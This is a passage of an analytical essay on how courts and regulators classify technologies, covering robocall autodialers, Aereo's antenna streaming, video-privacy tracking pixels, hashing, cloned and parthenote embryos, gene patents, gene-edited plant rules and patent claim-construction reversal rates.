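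The law's definition of an autodialer, quoted by Levenson (2021) in *Supreme Court Sides with Facebook and Limits Federal Robocall Ban*, covers equipment with "the capacity" to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial them. Telemarketers later moved to computers that dialed from lists of customers and didn't need to generate numbers. The FCC wanted the law to cover these systems too. In 2015 it decided that a device's capacity included functions it could gain through modification, such as new software. It set an outer limit by excluding rotary-dial phones.

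That limit excluded very little. Anyone can install a smartphone app that generates and dials random numbers, so on the FCC's reading every smartphone arguably had the capacity to be an autodialer.

In March 2018 the D.C. Circuit struck down this part of the order in *ACA International v. FCC*. Judge Srinivasan imagined a woman who gets ten people's mobile numbers from a mutual friend and invites them to a party by group text. Under the order, she could owe at least $5,000 because none of them had consented to the message. The court, as quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie, objected to the "eye-popping sweep" of a rule under which every smartphone user breaks federal law by making a call. The judges also found that the FCC had contradicted itself about whether an autodialer must be able to generate random numbers.

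The D.C. Circuit asked how much it takes to turn a device into an autodialer, and whether "the simple flipping of a switch" would be enough. Jones Day, a law firm that represented one of the challengers, quotes this in Mondaq's *Back To The Statute DC Circuit Levels The TCPA Playing Field*. The FCC's reading, which counted a device's potential capacity, had no workable limit like the one the Supreme Court later found for gun kits. The D.C. Circuit did not offer its own definition.

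The Supreme Court took a different approach three years later. Facebook kept texting Noah Duguid that someone had tried to log in to his account, although he had never had one. The company had probably stored his number because a previous owner used it. Facebook's system texted numbers from a list, and a federal appeals court in California had held that a system that stored numbers and dialled them automatically was an autodialer.

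The dispute was over whether "using a random or sequential number generator" applies only to "produce" or also to "store". If it applies only to "produce", as Duguid argued, the definition covers any device that stores and dials numbers. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for Facebook, and the majority held that the phrase applies to both verbs. Justice Sotomayor compared the definition to a school rule that students must not complete or check any homework using online help sites, which nobody would read as banning homework done without those sites. Courthouse News quotes her as writing that Duguid's reading would cover "virtually all modern cell phones".

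Storing a number with a number generator sounds odd. Sotomayor suggested in a footnote that a machine might use a generator to decide the order in which it picks numbers from a list, and plaintiffs soon argued that modern marketing systems work this way. In 2022 the appeals court in California rejected this argument and held that the generator must produce the telephone numbers themselves.

*Duguid* narrowed the function that equipment must have the capacity to perform, but did not say how much modification "capacity" allows. An app could still give a smartphone that narrower function. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia addressed this problem in 2022 by holding that callers are liable only if they use the equipment's number-generating function to make the call.

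None of these rulings depended on a misunderstanding of telephones. But the autodialer category now mainly covers machines that few callers need, and a company can text a million people from a stored list without its system counting as an autodialer. Other rules still restrict prerecorded voices and unwanted telemarketing. Sotomayor accepted that people disliked automated texts, but thought Congress would have to change the definition.

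### An antenna for every subscriber

Autodialer makers did not design their machines around the definition. Aereo, the company that streamed broadcast television in New York and other cities, designed its whole system around copyright law. It kept thousands of antennas, each about the size of a dime, in a central warehouse. When a subscriber chose a programme on its website:

1. Aereo's server assigned her an antenna that nobody else was using and tuned it to the right channel.
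2. Other equipment converted the signal into data that could travel over the internet.
3. The server saved the data in a folder reserved for her.
4. Once it had saved a few seconds, the server began streaming the programme to her from that copy.

If a thousand people watched the same football match, Aereo used a thousand antennas and made a thousand copies. One antenna and one copy would have been cheaper, but Aereo's lawyers wanted to avoid a "public performance", which would have required the broadcasters' permission.

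Their plan relied on a 2008 decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. The cable company Cablevision had offered customers a video recorder that sat in the company's building instead of under their televisions. The system kept a separate copy for each customer, even when a thousand people recorded the same show. The Copyright Act gives copyright owners control over transmitting a performance "to the public". The court held that playing back a recording was not a transmission to the public, because only the customer who had made the copy could receive it.

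Aereo applied the same reasoning to live television, and in 2013 the Second Circuit agreed. Judge Denny Chin dissented, calling the system a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance" that served no purpose except to get around the statute.

The broadcasters relied on an older history. In the 1950s and 1960s, companies in hilly areas put up tall antennas and ran cables from them to houses with poor reception. In *Fortnightly* (1968), the Supreme Court held that such a company did not "perform" the programmes, because it merely improved its customers' reception and so was more like a viewer than a broadcaster. In *Teleprompter* (1974), the Court said the same about systems that brought in signals from distant cities. Congress disagreed, and in the Copyright Act of 1976 it widened the definition of performing, added the clause on transmission to the public, and gave cable systems a compulsory licence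 to retransmit programmes for a fee set by law. JPTOS's *Am. Broad. Co. v. Aereo, Inc* sets out this part of the Supreme Court's reasoning.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for the broadcasters in *American Broadcasting Cos. v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014). Justice Breyer wrote that Aereo was very similar to the cable companies Congress had intended to cover. He accepted that a cable system sends out every channel all the time, while Aereo's equipment did nothing until a subscriber chose a programme, but he thought this difference "means nothing to the subscriber". He was also unpersuaded by the separate copies, reasoning that a person who emails the same message to each of her friends separately has still sent it to all of them.

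In a dissent summarised by JD Supra, Justice Scalia called the majority's reasoning "guilt by resemblance". In his view, a company performs a work only if it chooses what to transmit, and Aereo's subscribers made that choice. He objected that the majority had replaced a rule about who performs with a vague test of whether something looks like cable television, without saying how much likeness was enough. He agreed that what Aereo was doing "ought not to be allowed", but thought the broadcasters should rely on other claims, such as the making of copies, or ask Congress to act.

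The majority may not have made a resemblance error. Breyer described the system accurately and then explained why the separate antennas and copies should not matter, given what Congress had done in 1976. His approach is close to a functional test, and it stops companies from escaping a rule by adding equipment that has no engineering purpose. But he left the status of online storage and remote recorders for later cases, and his opinion gives designers of those services little guidance about how much the services must differ from cable.

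### Like cable, but not a cable system

After losing, Aereo argued that if it was so much like a cable system, it should get the compulsory licence too. In July 2014 the Copyright Office refused to process its application, saying the licence did not cover retransmission over the internet. The Second Circuit had ruled the same way in 2012 about another streaming company, ivi, reasoning that Congress had meant the licence for local systems that improve reception, not for services that could reach the whole country.

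In October a trial judge, Alison Nathan, rejected Aereo's argument too. She reasoned that a company can resemble a cable system in how it performs works without being a cable system for every other purpose in the Copyright Act. Aereo filed for bankruptcy the following month.

Nathan's reasoning is logically sound, because different rules can depend on different features. What viewers receive may matter to whether a service is performing, while the licence may depend on whether the service is local. Still, Congress had adopted the two provisions together as a compromise, and Aereo was subject to the performance rule but denied the licence. Its service was also designed for local viewers, unlike ivi's. In 2015 a trial judge in California thought a similar company, FilmOn, could qualify for the licence. An appeals court found the statute ambiguous and reversed him in 2017, largely because it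 deferred to the Copyright Office. It did not hold that either side had misunderstood the technology.

### What a tracking pixel sends

In 1987 a reporter obtained a list of 146 films that Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork and his family had rented. Congress responded with the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988. Under the Act, a "video tape service provider" that knowingly discloses "personally identifiable information" about a customer owes her at least $2,500. That term includes information that identifies a person as having requested or obtained a particular video.

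Flipps Media ran a sports and entertainment streaming service called FITE. It had installed the Facebook Pixel, a piece of tracking code, and turned on an optional feature called PageView. The Second Circuit's *Solomon v. Flipps Media, Inc* (2025) describes what happened when a subscriber opened a video:

1. The page's code made her browser send a request to Facebook.
2. The request contained the address of the page and the title of the video.
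3. The request also carried a "cookie", a small text file that Facebook had previously placed on her browser. This contained her Facebook ID, a number unique to her account.
4. Facebook added the information to its profile of her, which let FITE show her targeted advertisements.

Web addresses cannot contain spaces, so browsers replace each space with the code %20. The title of one video therefore appeared in the request as follows:

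The%20Roast%20of%20Ric%20Flair

The ID number appeared after the label "c_user=". Detrina Solomon, a subscriber, alleged in a complaint that typing facebook.com/ followed by the number into a browser brings up its owner's profile.

Judges usually learn about such steps from the parties. In another case, the Fifth Circuit (2026) explained how a browser finds a web page and said in a footnote that it was describing the technology "as we understand it", mainly from briefs, earlier cases and scholarly commentary. The Second Circuit had less information in *Solomon*. The trial judge had dismissed the case before anyone produced evidence, so the appeals court relied on the complaint and one screenshot.

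### Identifiable to whom?

The First Circuit had considered a similar disclosure nine years earlier in *Yershov v. Gannett Satellite Info. Network, Inc.* (2016). Whenever somebody watched a clip on *USA Today*'s mobile app, its owner, Gannett, sent Adobe the clip's title, the phone's GPS coordinates and its Android ID. Adobe could link the ID to a name, an address and other information. The court held that the disclosed data could be personally identifiable information because it was reasonably foreseeable that Adobe would work out who had watched the clip. The judges compared this to a football referee announcing a foul by "No. 12 on the offense", which identifies the player to everyone with a game programme.

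Davis Wright Tremaine's *1st Circuit and FTC Address Definitions of "PII"* (2016) notes that *Yershov* also protected people who had neither paid for nor registered to use the app. Appeals courts in Philadelphia and California took a narrower view of identification in 2016 and 2017, asking whether an ordinary person could use the information to identify the viewer.

In May 2025 the Second Circuit adopted the ordinary-person test and ruled against Solomon, in an opinion by Judge Chin, who had objected strongly to Aereo's contrivance. He argued that the Act punishes a provider for what it *knowingly* discloses, so the provider's liability should not depend on how clever the recipient is. In 1988 Congress was thinking of a video clerk who leaks a customer's rentals. When Congress amended the Act in 2013, a witness asked it to cover IP addresses, but it left the definition unchanged. A 1998 law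 on children's privacy, by contrast, lists many kinds of identifier.

Chin then applied the test to the screenshot, which showed 29 lines of code. He accepted that the code contained the title, but thought it implausible that an ordinary person would recognise the string above as a title or know that the number after "c_user=" was a Facebook ID.

He did not say that the information was absent, so this is not strictly a readability error. As in the piano-roll case, the court made human readability part of the legal category. But his claim about the title is doubtful. Most people who saw "The%20Roast%20of%20Ric%20Flair" would probably guess that it was the name of something, even if they had never heard of the professional wrestler Ric Flair. His claim about the unlabelled ID is more convincing.

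The argument about knowledge is weaker than it looks. Solomon had proposed a narrower rule than the one in *Yershov*, under which a provider would be liable only if it *knew* that the recipient could identify the customer. FITE did not need to guess how sophisticated the recipient was, because it had installed Facebook's own code, which sent Facebook's own ID numbers back to Facebook.

In *Meta Pixels Case Dismissed by Second Circuit*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that there is no clear way to establish an ordinary person's technical expertise. The court's test was whether such a person could make the identification "with little or no extra effort", but it didn't say which tools the person may use. By 2026 anyone could paste the 29 lines into a free chatbot and ask what they meant. If that counts as little effort, the disclosure could become unlawful without any change in what the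 company sends.

Jennings and Dunbar-Gronke (2026), in *Video Privacy Law Litigation*, defend the court. Both work for WilmerHale, and Jennings regularly represents technology companies in such cases. They argue that websites constantly send technical data to other companies for security, debugging and analytics, and that a wide definition could make all of this unlawful on any page with a video. At $2,500 per violation, damages could be enormous. Under an ordinary-person test, companies also know in advance what they may send. These are good reasons to worry about *Yershov*, since almost any identifier can foreseeably be linked to someone, but they have less force against a rule limited to what the provider knows.

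### Why hashing does not hide a name

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, considers what the recipient can do with the data. It has long rejected the idea that *hashing* data makes it anonymous. A hash function turns an email address or phone number into a one-way fingerprint, as Tornado Cash's software does with a user's secret. The same input always gives the same fingerprint.

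Hashes can identify people because the same input always produces the same hash. Suppose a clinic sends an advertising company the hash of a patient's email address. The company hashes every address it already has and looks for a match. If it finds one, it has identified the patient without reversing the function. With phone numbers, it doesn't need a list. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes per second can try them all in 10 seconds.

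FTC staff repeated the point in July 2024 in a post called "No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous". One of their examples was BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had sent Facebook its users' hashed email addresses. According to the FTC's 2023 complaint, BetterHelp knew that Facebook would match the hashes to Facebook accounts and learn which account holders had sought therapy. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million.

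An ordinary person could learn nothing from a hashed address, so it would probably not identify anyone under the test in *Solomon*. The court and the FTC can hold different positions because they apply different laws. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that promises privacy and then sends out matchable data has broken its promise regardless of who can read the data. But the FTC describes how identification works more accurately, because advertising companies match records by machine and nobody has to read a name.

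### After Solomon

A month after *Solomon*, the Second Circuit dismissed a similar claim against the National Football League and said that *Solomon* had "effectively shut the door" on cases about the Pixel. *Solomon Cert Petition* (2025) asked the Supreme Court to choose between the two tests, but the Court declined on 8 December 2025 and later declined to hear the NFL case too. In April 2026 the plaintiff in *Golden v. NBCUniversal Media* (2026) argued to the Second Circuit that recent Supreme Court rulings had undermined *Solomon*. The judges replied that *Solomon* bound them, "regardless of any disagreement" she might have with its merits.

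Other courts remain divided. Dupree and Gelman (2026), in *Recent Developments in Video Privacy Protection Act Litigation*, describe three trial courts that reached different results on tracking pixels within two days.

The Supreme Court did agree to hear a case about another word in the Act. Michael Salazar subscribed to an online newsletter from Paramount and watched videos on one of its sports websites, and he says the site passed his viewing history to Facebook. The justices must decide whether subscribing to the newsletter makes him a "consumer", or whether the Act protects only people who rent, buy or subscribe to videos. At the hearing on 14 October 2026, Justice Kagan told Paramount's lawyer that companies could ask for consent or stop selling people's private information (Kunzelman, 2026, *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*). The Court had not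 ruled by early December, and a ruling on this question would not settle the disagreement over coded identifiers.

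## 2001–2026: Stem cells, isolated DNA and gene-edited plants

Laws about living things often describe how they come into being, because for a long time there was only one way to make them. A human embryo, for example, came from an egg and a sperm. Scientists then found other ways to make an egg start developing, and judges had to decide whether the results were embryos.

### Cloning and the 1990 Act

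The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 requires a licence for research on human embryos. It defines an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep without fertilisation. They removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from an unfertilised egg and replaced it with one from an adult sheep's body cell. The egg then developed as if a sperm had fertilised it.

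Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the ProLife Alliance, argued that the Act did not cover human embryos made in this way. He opposed cloning, and a ruling that it was unregulated would pressure Parliament to act. He won in the High Court in November 2001, and within three weeks Parliament had made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb.

The higher courts ruled against him, for reasons described in Adcock and Beyleveld's *Purposive Interpretation and the Regulation of Technology* (2007). The Court of Appeal added words to the definition so that fertilisation had to be complete only if the embryo came from fertilisation. In the House of Lords in 2003, Lord Bingham held that "where fertilisation is complete" concerned when the law starts treating something as an embryo, not how it was created. Parliament had wanted to regulate human embryos outside the body, and a cloned embryo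 might also develop into a child.

Bingham reasoned that Parliament could not have meant to leave out embryos made without fertilisation, because it did not know they were possible. *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, a commentary published by the Progress Educational Trust, called this "complete rubbish" and objected that his reading would cover whatever embryologists devised next. Parliament had already considered cloning. The trust's *Never mind the law on cloning* explains that the Act banned replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, but the technique scientists later developed uses an egg. The ban supports Bingham's view of Parliament's purpose, since Parliament evidently wanted to control cloning, but it also shows the risk of banning one particular procedure.

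His reading left some gaps. The Act requires consent from the people who provide the egg and sperm, and counts its 14-day limit on keeping an embryo from the day the two are mixed, but cloning involves no such mixing. Adcock and Beyleveld would have closed the gaps by treating nuclear replacement as a kind of fertilisation under the Act, which is odd as biology but fits the Act's purpose.

### An egg without a sperm

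The EU's highest court also had to interpret the word "embryo", in patent law. A 1998 directive bars patents on "uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes" without defining an embryo. Oliver Brüstle, a German researcher, held a patent on immature nerve cells, made from embryonic stem cells, that he hoped would help treat diseases such as Parkinson's. Greenpeace challenged the patent, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the directive meant.

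In *Oliver Brüstle v Greenpeace e.V.* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a *parthenote* is a human embryo. A parthenote is an unfertilised egg that scientists have made divide using chemicals or electricity, a process called *parthenogenesis*. The court said it would not go into medical or ethical questions, but its reasoning depended on the scientific claim that a parthenote is "capable of commencing the process of development of a human being" just as a fertilised egg is. The judges took this claim from the written observations of the parties and several governments.

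A parthenote does start out much like a fertilised egg. Within about five days it becomes a hollow ball of cells that resembles the *blastocyst* a fertilised egg forms. The inner cells of a blastocyst form the body, and the outer layer forms the placenta and other supporting tissue. The High Court of Justice's *International Stem Cell Corporation v Comptroller General of Patents* (2013) explains that a parthenote gets no further because some genes are *imprinted*, meaning that only the copy from one particular parent works. Several genes needed for the supporting tissue work only when inherited from the father, and a parthenote has no DNA from a father.

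| How development started | Copies of such a gene | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fertilisation | Mother's (off), father's (on) | 1 |
| Nucleus from an adult's body cell | Mother's (off), father's (on) | 1 |
| Parthenogenesis, with the egg's chromosomes doubled | Mother's (off), mother's (off) | 0 |

Unlike a parthenote, a cloned egg can therefore in principle develop to birth. Mouse parthenotes survive for at most 10 days of a 21-day pregnancy, and rabbit parthenotes for 10 or 11 days of a 31-day pregnancy.

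### What the judges had been told

Those who submitted written observations in *Brüstle* disagreed about how parthenotes compared with fertilised eggs. Brüstle compared the two, but only up to day 14 and before implantation in the womb. Greenpeace equated them without giving a technical reason. Portugal thought it "reasonable to accept" that a parthenote could become a human being, but admitted that nobody had proved it. Sweden thought it too early to decide, the European Commission said the matter was unclear, and the UK was equivocal at best. The German court had written that science had not settled the question. This summary comes from a company that wanted the ruling changed, but its opponent, the British patent office, agreed there had been no consensus.

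Yves Bot, the Advocate General who advised the court, had written that parthenotes were embryos in so far as the process produced totipotent cells, each of which can develop into a complete human being. The judges left out this condition. Brüstle's patent did not depend on parthenotes, which may be why nobody looked at them more closely.

### How the court changed its mind

International Stem Cell Corporation had applied for two British patents on stem cells and corneal tissue made from parthenotes. In August 2012 a hearing officer at the patent office found that parthenotes cannot develop into a human being, but he refused the applications because he thought *Brüstle* required it. He had seen only the UK government's observations in that case. The company then obtained most of the other observations and appealed. After reading them, the patent office agreed that the EU court should consider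 the matter again.

The judge who heard the appeal, Henry Carr, thought *Brüstle* was ambiguous. "Commencing the process" might mean starting a process that leads to a human being, or just starting to develop as a fertilised egg does. On the second reading, the EU court had made no scientific mistake, because parthenotes do start that way. Carr referred a new question to the court and included the missing fact, describing parthenotes as "incapable of developing into human beings".

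Kluwer Patent Blog's *Patentability of biotechnological inventions before the CJEU* (2014) reports that in July 2014 a different Advocate General, Pedro Cruz Villalón, concluded that the observations in *Brüstle* had probably given the court the wrong impression. The court agreed with him that December in *International Stem Cell Corporation v Comptroller General of Patents* (2014). It held that an unfertilised egg is an embryo only if, in light of current science, it has "the inherent capacity of developing into a human being", and left the British court to apply that test.

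The judges explained that in 2011 it had been "apparent from the written observations" that parthenotes had this capacity. The file was less clear than that, since Sweden and the Commission had both expressed doubts. But by its own account, the court misclassified parthenotes in 2011. It relied on a false claim about how they develop, and correcting that claim changed the result.

The correction took just over three years. It required a company willing to pay for an appeal and an opponent willing to concede that the file was unclear. It was easier because the court had based its 2011 ruling on a claim about what a parthenote could do. When that claim turned out to be false, the judges could change the classification and still hold that the directive protects human dignity.

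The law might still treat a parthenote as an embryo if scientists alter it. The company had amended its applications to exclude any genetic manipulation that might overcome imprinting, and the 2014 ruling covers only a parthenote "in itself". This limit matters because researchers in China reported in 2022 that they had produced a live mouse from a single unfertilised egg by editing the chemical marks that control imprinting. The court's phrase "inherent capacity" already assumes some outside help, since an embryo in a dish cannot become a baby without a womb. The test allows for the womb but not for the editing, which is a reasonable limit, though the court did not explain it.

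Brüstle's patent survived in amended form. According to the Progress Educational Trust, the German court eventually decided that the stem cells could not develop into a human being on their own.

### Reading a gene

The US Supreme Court considered patents on human genes in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013, reproduced by FindLaw). Myriad, a Utah company, had located the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes. Certain mutations in these genes can raise a woman's risk of breast cancer from the American average of 12 to 13 per cent to between 50 and 80 per cent. Myriad's patents covered the genes once isolated from the rest of a person's DNA. A laboratory has to isolate the genes to test a patient, so Myriad used its patents to stop other laboratories from offering the test.

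DNA is a chain of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T. Most human genes contain *introns*, which the cell removes before it uses the gene to make a protein, and *exons*, which it keeps. In this short invented gene, the intron is in small letters:

ATGGCTgtaagtccagTGGTAA

DNA has two matching strands, of which only one is shown. The cell uses the gene as follows:

1. It copies the gene into RNA, a similar molecule with U in place of T: AUGGCUguaaguccagUGGUAA.
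2. It cuts out the intron and joins the exons, which gives messenger RNA: AUGGCUUGGUAA.
3. It reads the messenger RNA three letters at a time. AUG, GCU and UGG each call for a particular amino acid, and UAA means stop. The cell links the amino acids into a protein.

A laboratory can also start from the messenger RNA and turn it back into DNA. The result, called *complementary DNA* or cDNA, has no intron:

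ATGGCTTGGTAA

All nine justices agreed that Myriad could not patent the isolated gene but could patent the cDNA. Isolating the made-up gene means cutting it out of a much longer chain without changing a letter, so its sequence is a product of nature. The cDNA sequence does not normally occur in human DNA, because the intron separates GCT from TGG. The real BRCA1 gene has about 80,000 letters, of which only about 5,500 are in exons.

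The Court made an exception for very short pieces of cDNA. Some of Myriad's claims covered any 15 letters in a row. In the invented gene, the piece ATGGCT is the same in the cDNA as in the chromosome, so it would not be eligible for a patent. The piece GCTTGG spans the join between the exons and is found only in the cDNA.

### Chemical or information?

The appeals court judges had disagreed about what a gene is under patent law. Judge Lourie treated it as a chemical. Isolating a gene breaks the chemical bonds at both ends, which makes a new molecule, and in his view the information it carries was irrelevant. Judge Bryson replied that there is "no magic to a chemical bond" and that the sequence was the same as in the body. Judge Moore agreed with Lourie's result, but mainly because the Patent Office had granted such patents for years and companies had relied on them.

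Justice Thomas, writing for the Supreme Court, agreed with Bryson. He pointed out that Myriad had described its invention by its sequence, not its chemistry. If the patent had covered one particular molecule, he reasoned, a competitor could have avoided it by isolating the gene with one extra base pair attached, and Myriad would not have accepted that.

His argument is convincing for isolated DNA, but it fits cDNA less well. The cDNA carries the same instructions for the protein as the natural gene, and it has the same sequence as the messenger RNA that cells make, with T in place of U. The patents' challengers argued that nature had dictated this sequence too. Thomas answered that "the lab technician unquestionably creates something new", which sounds more like Lourie's view. The result is defensible if one compares only DNA sequences, because the cDNA differs from anything in the chromosome.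 But Thomas doesn't really justify comparing it with the chromosome instead of the messenger RNA.

Thomas's introduction to the biology contains some mistakes. He wrote that messenger RNA "creates amino acids" and that the cell's machinery synthesises them as the code directs, when the machinery links existing amino acids. The Court's official summary also calls cDNA "composite DNA", but neither mistake affected the result.

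Justice Scalia refused to join that section. He wrote that he could not affirm the details of molecular biology "on my own knowledge or even my own belief". After reading the lower courts' opinions and the experts' briefs, he would affirm only that the isolated DNA is identical to the same stretch in its natural state, and that cDNA is not normally present in nature. This is a sensible way to write a judgment, though people have made fun of it. Later courts can see which technical facts the decision depends on, and challengers know which facts to attack. This approach doesn't make those two facts more reliable, because Scalia learned them from the same briefs as everyone else.

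### X-rays and scissors

Plant breeders have changed DNA on purpose for about a century. In *random mutagenesis*, they expose seeds to radiation or chemicals that damage DNA in many places. The cells repair the damage imperfectly, which leaves mutations scattered through the genome. Breeders then grow thousands of the seeds, keep the few plants with a useful new trait, and cross them with ordinary plants to remove unwanted mutations. Some red grapefruit and malting barley come from this method.

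In *targeted editing*, the breeder chooses the place. The best-known tool, CRISPR, consists of a protein that cuts DNA and a piece of RNA that guides it to a matching sequence of about 20 letters. The cell repairs the cut and often loses or gains a letter or two. Suppose the invented gene above loses the first G of GCT. The cell still reads its message in threes, so everything after that point changes:

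Before: ATG GCT TGG TAA

After: ATG CTT GGT AA

The second and third amino acids are now different and the stop signal is gone, which usually disables a gene. An X-ray could cause exactly the same change, but it would probably cause many others as well. CRISPR also sometimes cuts in the wrong place, though usually far less often.

Neither method necessarily adds anything from another species. *Transgenesis* does, for example when a company gives maize a bacterial gene that makes the plant poisonous to insects. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) cites a comparison of CRISPR to a scalpel and the older methods of transgenesis to a blacksmith's hammer. The comparison is about precision and does not show that edited plants are safe, because a breeder can make a harmful change precisely.

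### The EU ruling of 2018

An EU directive of 2001 requires a risk assessment, authorisation and labelling for genetically modified organisms (GMOs). It counts mutagenesis as a form of genetic modification but exempts it because, according to the preamble, the directive should not apply to techniques with a long safety record. Nobody was using CRISPR in 2001, and a French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, later asked the courts whether the exemption covered the newer methods.

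In July 2018 the Court of Justice held in case C-528/16 that the exemption did not cover plants made with methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. Those plants had to go through the full procedure, while plants made with radiation stayed exempt. The judges relied on the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act before they are certain of a danger. They thought the risks of the new methods might be similar to those of transgenesis, and noted that they could produce modified varieties much faster and in greater numbers.

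The court was interpreting an exemption based on experience, and in 2018 there was little experience with edited crops. Many plant scientists found it absurd to regulate the more precise method more strictly, but the court did not deny that it was more precise. The point about speed is also reasonable, because if breeders release many more new plants each year, people have less time to notice problems with any one of them.

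The comparison with transgenesis is harder to defend for small edits, which add no foreign gene. The safety record also belongs to the method rather than the plant. A newly irradiated barley was exempt despite having no safety record of its own, while an edited barley with the same mutation was not exempt. The ruling is therefore better described as the court enforcing the legislature's process-based rule than as a misclassification.

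It was also hard to enforce. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) accepts that if two plants have identical DNA, no laboratory test can show whether breeders made them differently. An inspector who suspects that a shipment of grain contains an edited variety may have only the exporter's paperwork as evidence.

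### Two categories of edited plant

That regulation, which the EU adopted on 17 June 2026, divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once a national authority has verified this, the GMO rules no longer apply. Other edited plants fall into category 2 and remain under those rules, with some adaptations. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and until then the existing GMO rules cover all edited plants.

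A category 1 plant must stay within limits on the size of each modification, the number in each protein-coding sequence, and the total number, though deletions can be any size. The limit on the total depends on how many copies of its genome the plant has, so bread wheat, with six, may have three times as many modifications as barley, with two. Breeders may also insert genes from plants that could cross with the one they are editing, provided the insertion doesn't create a new combination by interrupting an existing gene.

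These limits roughly measure how much a plant differs from what conventional breeding can produce, and they are easy to check against a list of edits. But they are a poor guide to the plant's traits. Changing a single DNA letter can make a plant resistant to a weedkiller, whereas twenty changes elsewhere may have no visible effect.

The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the reform as a move to regulating plants by their final genetic make-up instead of how they were made. That is mostly right, but the method still matters in some cases. Edited plants designed to tolerate herbicides cannot enter category 1, because growing them badly can produce resistant weeds or lead farmers to spray more. According to the preamble, this can happen "regardless of the breeding technique", yet a conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance falls outside the GMO rules. Regnault-Roger and colleagues also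 point out that edited farm animals and microorganisms have no equivalent of category 1. The regulation's stated reason is that scientists know less about them.

### Bacteria and gene guns

The US Department of Agriculture began regulating genetically engineered plants in 1987 under its powers over plant pests, which are organisms that damage plants. The rules covered an engineered plant if a listed pest had supplied some of the DNA or carried it into the plant, or if the plant was itself a pest.

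At the time this covered most engineered crops. Engineers usually relied on *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by inserting some of its own DNA into their cells. They replaced the tumour-causing genes with the genes they wanted, and often used a short sequence from a plant virus to switch the new genes on. A *gene gun* instead delivers DNA without a pest, by firing tiny metal particles coated with DNA into the plant's cells.

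In 2011 the department decided that its rules did not cover a lawn grass that the company Scotts had engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Scotts had used a gene gun and no DNA from a pest. If it had used *Agrobacterium* to insert the same gene, it would have needed the department's permission. The choice of tool did not affect whether the grass might spread and become hard to kill. In 2016 the department also said it would not regulate a mushroom that a university researcher had edited with CRISPR to brown more slowly, because the finished mushroom contained no pest DNA.

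The department needed a legal basis to act, and its statutes gave it power over pests. The use of a disarmed pest was a plausible reason to review a plant, so the original trigger was not a mistake about biology. After three decades of experience, the department no longer thought that using *Agrobacterium* made a plant more likely to become a pest.

In 2020 the US Department of Agriculture replaced its rules on genetically engineered plants. It exempted certain plants with a single change that conventional breeding could also produce, such as one deletion or one substituted DNA letter. For most others, it reviewed the combination of the plant, its new trait and the "mechanism of action" by which the gene produced the trait. Once the department had cleared a combination, other developers could use that combination without another review, however they inserted the gene. The rules still applied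 only to genetic engineering, so the department first considered how a plant was made and then its traits.

Farming and environmental groups sued. In December 2024 James Donato, a federal judge in California, vacated the 2020 rules, holding that the department had not properly explained its exemptions given its earlier statements about the risks. He did not decide whether edited plants are dangerous. The ruling restored the older regulations, under which it mattered whether a developer had used a plant pest. Developers again had a reason to use a gene gun, or to breed out every trace of bacterial DNA, even if this made no difference to the plant's effect on a field.

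### Why regulate how something was made?

Process triggers have a practical advantage over rules about effects. A breeder knows which method she is using from the start, but she can't know how the plant will behave until she has grown it. A rule about the method can therefore apply before anything leaves the greenhouse. Rules based on training compute, a measure of how an AI model was made, are appealing partly for the same reason. The method can also be useful evidence of risk when regulators have no good test for the harm itself. That evidence becomes less useful as they learn more about the products, so a rule based on it needs a review date.

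Some people also care about the process itself. In AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026), Luigi Tozzi of the campaign group Safe Food Advocacy Europe complains that the EU has created a class of "invisible and undetectable" plants. Other critics worry about organic farmers who want to keep edited crops out of their supply, and about large seed companies using patents to strengthen their position. A shopper who objects to gene editing as such has not misunderstood the plant's DNA. She wants to know whether the plant was edited, which a test of the finished plant cannot show, so a process trigger is the right kind of rule for her. But where an edited plant is identical to a natural one, the reliability of a label would depend entirely on the records that breeders, millers and importers keep.

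## How often judges get technical questions wrong

US patent litigation offers evidence of how common technical mistakes are, which famous cases can't show. For years, a single appeals court rechecked trial judges' answers to technical questions, and researchers counted how often it disagreed.

A patent ends with numbered sentences called *claims*, which define what the owner can stop other people from making. Before deciding whether a competitor has infringed a patent, a court must decide what the words in the claims mean, a step called *claim construction*. The Supreme Court gave this job to judges instead of juries in *Markman v. Westview* (1996). The judge must read each term as an ordinary practitioner in the field would. The losing side can appeal to the Federal Circuit, which hears all patent appeals. Until 2015, the Federal Circuit decided these questions *de novo*, meaning without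 deferring to the trial judge.

### The reversal rate

In *Are District Court Judges Equipped to Resolve Patent Cases?* (2001), the law professor Kimberly Moore collected all 323 claim construction appeals that the Federal Circuit decided from April 1996 to the end of 2000. They involved 496 disputed terms. Some were technical, such as "memory selection second switch means", but judges also had trouble with ordinary words like "a", "between" and "when". Moore extended the count to 2003 in a second article, and David Schwartz's *Practice Makes Perfect?* (2008) extended it to June 2007, with 952 appeals.

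| Study | Period | Terms the trial judge got wrong | Appeals with at least one wrong term | Appeals in which this overturned the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 2001 | 1996–2000 | 28% | 33% | 27% |
| Moore, 2005 | 1996–2003 | 34.5% | 37.5% | 29.7% |
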